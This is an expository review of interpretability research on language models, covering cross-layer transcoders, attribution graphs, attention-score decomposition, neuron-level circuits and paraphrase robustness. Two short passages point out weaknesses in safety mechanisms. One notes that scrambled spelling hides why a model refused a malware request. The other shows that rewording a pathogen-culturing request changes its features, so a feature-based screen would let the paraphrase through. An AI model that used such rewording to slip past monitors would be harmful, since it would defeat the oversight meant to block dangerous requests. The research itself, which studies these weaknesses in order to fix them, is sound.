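To follow a computation through a whole model, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the MLP layers at once with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream in one layer but can write to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. If $a_k$ contains the activations of the features that read in layer $k$, the substitute for the output of MLP layer $\ell$ is

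$$\hat y_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a_k.$$

The sparsity penalty also differs from that of an ordinary transcoder. A feature with activation $a$ and decoder vectors of combined length $\|w\|$ adds $\lambda \tanh(c\,\|w\|\,a)$ to the loss, where $c$ is a constant. If $c\,\|w\|\,a$ doubles from 2 to 4, the tanh rises only from 0.96 to 1.00, whereas an ordinary transcoder's penalty would double. The penalty therefore comes closer to counting active features.

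Cross-layer transcoders give shorter explanations because their features can write to several layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produce a chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merges this chain into features that read in layer 1. But the merged version leaves out another pattern in the chain, in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other from layer to layer. If the original model does this too, the shorter explanation is wrong about how the model works.

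The largest substitute for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original for 50 per cent of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the match would probably be better on ordinary text. The substitute's error in reconstructing the MLP outputs was about 11.5 per cent, with an average of 88 features active per token. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and its error was 21.7 per cent.

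To explain one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the part of each MLP layer's output that the features miss. If a layer raises a word's score by 3 and the features account for 2.5 of it, an "error node" supplies the other 0.5. They also fix the attention weights and the normalisation at their values in the original run. These corrections guarantee that the substitute gives exactly the same output as the model, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right.

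From this they draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate next tokens, and each edge shows how much one node directly adds to another. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so they prune it, which typically removes about 90 per cent of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20 per cent.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of the prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph suggests that it does so in steps:

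1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals in general.
3. These and the Texas features together activate features that promote "Austin".

There is also a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas. To check that the original model uses the route through Texas, Lindsey and colleagues intervened on groups of features. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

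Because these tests changed the answers of the original model, they are much better evidence than the graph alone. But inhibition here meant setting features to a negative multiple of their normal activation, which never happens naturally. The tests are therefore stronger evidence that the features can control the answer than of how much they normally contribute to it. The example is also one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

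A graph for the 18-layer model shows how it completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One path starts at the name and promotes basketball, while another starts at "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general. This resembles the separate contributions that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia 2.8B. One feature in layer 1 already responds to the full name. Nanda and colleagues had looked for this kind of unit among the neurons without success. Other features in the same group are harder to interpret, including one that fires more strongly on "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan".

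### Why did the head attend there?

Attribution graphs can leave out attention heads, just as diagrams of heads can leave out an MLP layer between two heads. An edge between features at different positions can combine the effects of several heads, and it doesn't show why those heads attended to the source feature's position.

For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An induction head could do this by attending to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The attribution graph has an edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it doesn't show the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues could already explain this kind of match in their two-layer models in 2021, so in this respect the newer method is a step back. Ameisen and colleagues also held the attention weights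 fixed in their perturbation experiments, so the experiments couldn't have revealed the omission.

The remedy in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) is to divide each attention score among pairs of features. Suppose a sparse autoencoder describes the vector at the current position as a sum of features $u_a$ with activations $\alpha_a$, and the vector at an earlier position as a sum of features $v_b$ with activations $\beta_b$. Before scaling, the score is then

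$$\sum_a \sum_b \alpha_a\, \beta_b\; u_a^\top W_{QK}\, v_b,$$

plus terms for biases and for what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 3$ and $u^\top W_{QK}\, v = 0.5$, that pair contributes 3 to the score. With 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 such pairs for every two positions, so researchers look only at the largest.

In the Aunt Sally example, the method recovers both steps of induction. Heads at the first "Sally" match features for first names with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", and bring back the information that this is an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads look partly for any name and partly for the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues scaled down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the important heads use them to compute their attention scores. The model then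 suggested typical names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

These heads therefore seem to match by meaning as well as by exact token, unlike the simplest induction head. But Kamath and colleagues left out information about word order, so we don't know how much that information contributes.

Attention matters even more in multiple-choice questions. When Haiku is asked when the Second World War ended and given three options, the original graph connects the letter "B" in the question with the answer "B" but does not show why the model chose that option. The pairs of features show that the heads attend more to text where a "correct answer" feature is active. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed this feature at the right option and added it to a wrong one, the model's choice changed. This explains how the heads find the right option, but the model must first have recognised that 1945 is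 correct.

The method has two limitations. Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders to separate the contributions of individual heads, so the connections through MLP layers again depend on the prompt. Their method therefore explains attention better but MLP layers less well. It also explains scores rather than attention weights. A score of 3 gives a position a weight of 0.95 if its only competitor scores 0, but 0.5 if the competitor also scores 3, so a full explanation has to include why the head didn't attend elsewhere.

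Other work addresses the same question without attribution graphs. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the query-key space into a few interpretable parts, then measures how much each part adds to an attention score and how much of the score remains unexplained. Head diagrams and attribution graphs don't report these amounts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic researchers built for inspecting what a head does across many texts.

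### Can circuits use the model's own neurons?

Subject-verb agreement allows a more direct comparison between learned features and neurons. In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits, which are built from the features of sparse autoencoders. Yao and colleagues report that the agreement circuits from Marks's group for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B had fewer than 250 nodes. In the usual evaluation, such a circuit can also contain an autoencoder's error term, so some of its faithfulness may come from a part that nobody can interpret.

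Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used Marks and colleagues' agreement benchmark to test whether the autoencoders are needed. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with about 459,000 MLP neurons, and scored each unit's contribution to the logit difference between the singular and the plural verb. They kept the highest-scoring units as the circuit and replaced the others with averages. On their scale, a faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model with every unit ablated.

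One of two changes that made the neuron circuits much smaller than in earlier comparisons was to use the activations of the neurons themselves as units. Earlier work had used each coordinate of an MLP layer's output, but these coordinates are arbitrary directions in the residual stream. Switching to neuron activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

Second, Arora and colleagues stopped scoring units with integrated gradients, the method Dai and colleagues used for knowledge neurons, which averages a unit's effect over a range of activations. They used relevance patching instead, which holds the non-linear parts of the model at their current values and needs only one gradient calculation. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. Ablating them also removed nearly all of the behaviour, so the circuit was close to complete by this test. Circuits built from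 sparse autoencoder features were not clearly smaller.

Relevance patching also freezes the attention weights, so it could overlook neurons that influence where a head attends. But Arora and colleagues evaluated the circuits in the original model, with the attention weights computed normally. If the method had missed many important neurons of this kind, replacing their activations with averages should have made the circuits less faithful.

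The bigger limitation is that every attention head kept running, as in Naganna and colleagues' test of arithmetic neurons. The result therefore doesn't explain how the heads carry grammatical number to the verb. The 18-neuron circuit in Pythia-1B is more informative in this respect because it also specifies the head.

An explanation can also be long even if it includes few neurons. When Arora and colleagues selected connections as well as neurons, starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to get more than 80 per cent faithfulness. Nobody can read a diagram of that size, and Arora and colleagues name the size of their circuits as a limitation.

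They then traced the Dallas example in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The method found 257 neurons, and they picked 23 with especially meaningful automatically generated descriptions. These fell into six groups like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as neurons for Texas and neurons that promote capitals. Changing the activations in five of the six groups changed the model's top prediction, and suppressing the Texas group produced capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron was enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital.

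This result also matters for transcoders, because one wouldn't expect neurons in a different model to behave the same way if the step through Texas existed only in the substitute for Haiku. However, Arora and colleagues already knew the groups from the earlier study when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons, and they chose the strength of each intervention separately. The result is therefore better evidence that both models use such a step than that the two circuits match in detail.

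It is still unclear whether cross-layer transcoders or neurons are the better units. Ameisen and colleagues report that cross-layer transcoders clearly beat neurons on their measures of readability and of how much of a graph the units could explain. Arora and colleagues object that the comparison kept only neurons above an activation threshold, instead of running the same tracing method on all neurons. They also report that relevance patching did best among attribution methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, but that result compares ways of scoring units rather than the units themselves. A fair test would use cross-layer transcoders and neurons on the same model and behaviour, and compare the size of the circuits and how well people can predict the effects of interventions from them.

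### When the substitute and the model disagree

The most obvious objection to transcoders is that they leave part of the computation in error nodes. These nodes affect later features but have no inputs, so a path traced back from the output ends when it reaches one. On one prompt, about 61 per cent of the influence on the output traced back to the input tokens with a cross-layer transcoder, and 37 per cent with single-layer ones. In both cases, the rest started at error nodes.

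Errors are worst on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This matters for safety because people who want to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text.

A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a correct explanation either. A substitute could match a layer on the substitute's training data by memorising answers that the layer calculates, and it would then fail on new inputs.

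Ameisen and colleagues looked for such differences by making the same changes in the original model and in the substitute for a given prompt. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. But the differences grew quickly over further layers, especially in the size of the effects, and substitutes with more features did somewhat worse. In a more encouraging test, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. The graphs are therefore useful for finding which features matter, but less reliable for predicting exactly what a change will do many layers later.

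The labels can mislead too. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active in all of them. They found none, because the transcoder had split "say *during*" into features for narrower contexts. Larger transcoders reconstruct better but split features even more finely, which can make the general concept harder to find. Researchers work around this by grouping features by hand, so the resulting diagram depends partly on their judgement.

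Attribution graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the model's behavior. In Haiku, features for familiar people suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing about this suppression, but a graph of active features doesn't show it. Ameisen and colleagues found the inactive features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This method works only if researchers already have an idea of which prompts to compare.

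### Do the explanations survive a paraphrase?

In September 2026, Ladner and Althoff argued in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers should test substitutes on inputs chosen to break them, not just on ordinary text. In their main example, the strongest features for a request about culturing a pathogen describe pathogens, but when the request is reworded, the strongest features describe workplace culture. Someone screening requests by these features would block the original request and allow the reworded one.

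They measured how much the 20 strongest features changed when they replaced one word with a synonym, and when a language model rephrased the whole sentence. On the measure of overlap that Hanna and colleagues used for circuits, 0.54 means that 14 of the 20 features stay the same, and 0.13 means that fewer than 5 do. The table gives averages over all layers for some of the substitutes:

| Model and substitute | One synonym | Whole sentence rephrased |
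|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |

Neither kind of substitute is consistently more stable. The largest loss of overlap in the paper, 95 per cent, comes from the worst layer of the GPT-2 sparse autoencoder, which is much less stable than the others.

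A good explanation should show some of these changes. Many features in early layers respond to particular words, so replacing "big" with "large" should change them. We also can't tell from a changed list of features whether the substitute is wrong or the model itself processes the new sentence differently.

To separate the two, Ladner and Althoff compare the outputs of the substitute and the layer it replaces. For a transcoder, they ask for the smallest number $\delta$ such that

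$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(h) - \mathrm{TC}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta$$

for every vector $h$ in a region around the original input that contains its paraphrases. The norm picks out the coordinate with the largest difference. They search for bad inputs to get a lower limit on $\delta$, and use a mathematical verifier to prove an upper limit. In GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, so the growing gap isn't just a result of loose proofs. The gap was also generally larger for transcoders than for sparse autoencoders, which have the easier task of reconstructing their own input.

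This is a stronger guarantee than an average error on sample texts, but it is hard to interpret. The region also contains points between the vectors of real paraphrases. Text may never produce those points, so the true error on text could be well below the proven limit. Ladner and Althoff don't say how small $\delta$ has to be for an explanation to be useful. They also check each layer separately, because their verifier can't yet handle a whole model.

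Error nodes correct the mismatch on a single prompt, but Ladner and Althoff argue that such corrections defeat the purpose of finding a mechanism that holds across inputs. They instead train the substitute on whole regions of possible inputs. For a sparse autoencoder in layer 6 of GPT-2, this lowered the proven upper limit by about 90 per cent and left an average of only 13.9 features active. Even so, only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to survive a paraphrase.

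The model may be partly responsible for the instability, because GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21 per cent of the single-synonym replacements. Repeating the test only on paraphrases that leave the model's prediction unchanged would help show how much of the instability comes from the substitute. The test would also be worth repeating on larger models. Ladner and Althoff's models have at most about 2 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is two years old, so these figures may not hold for current frontier models.
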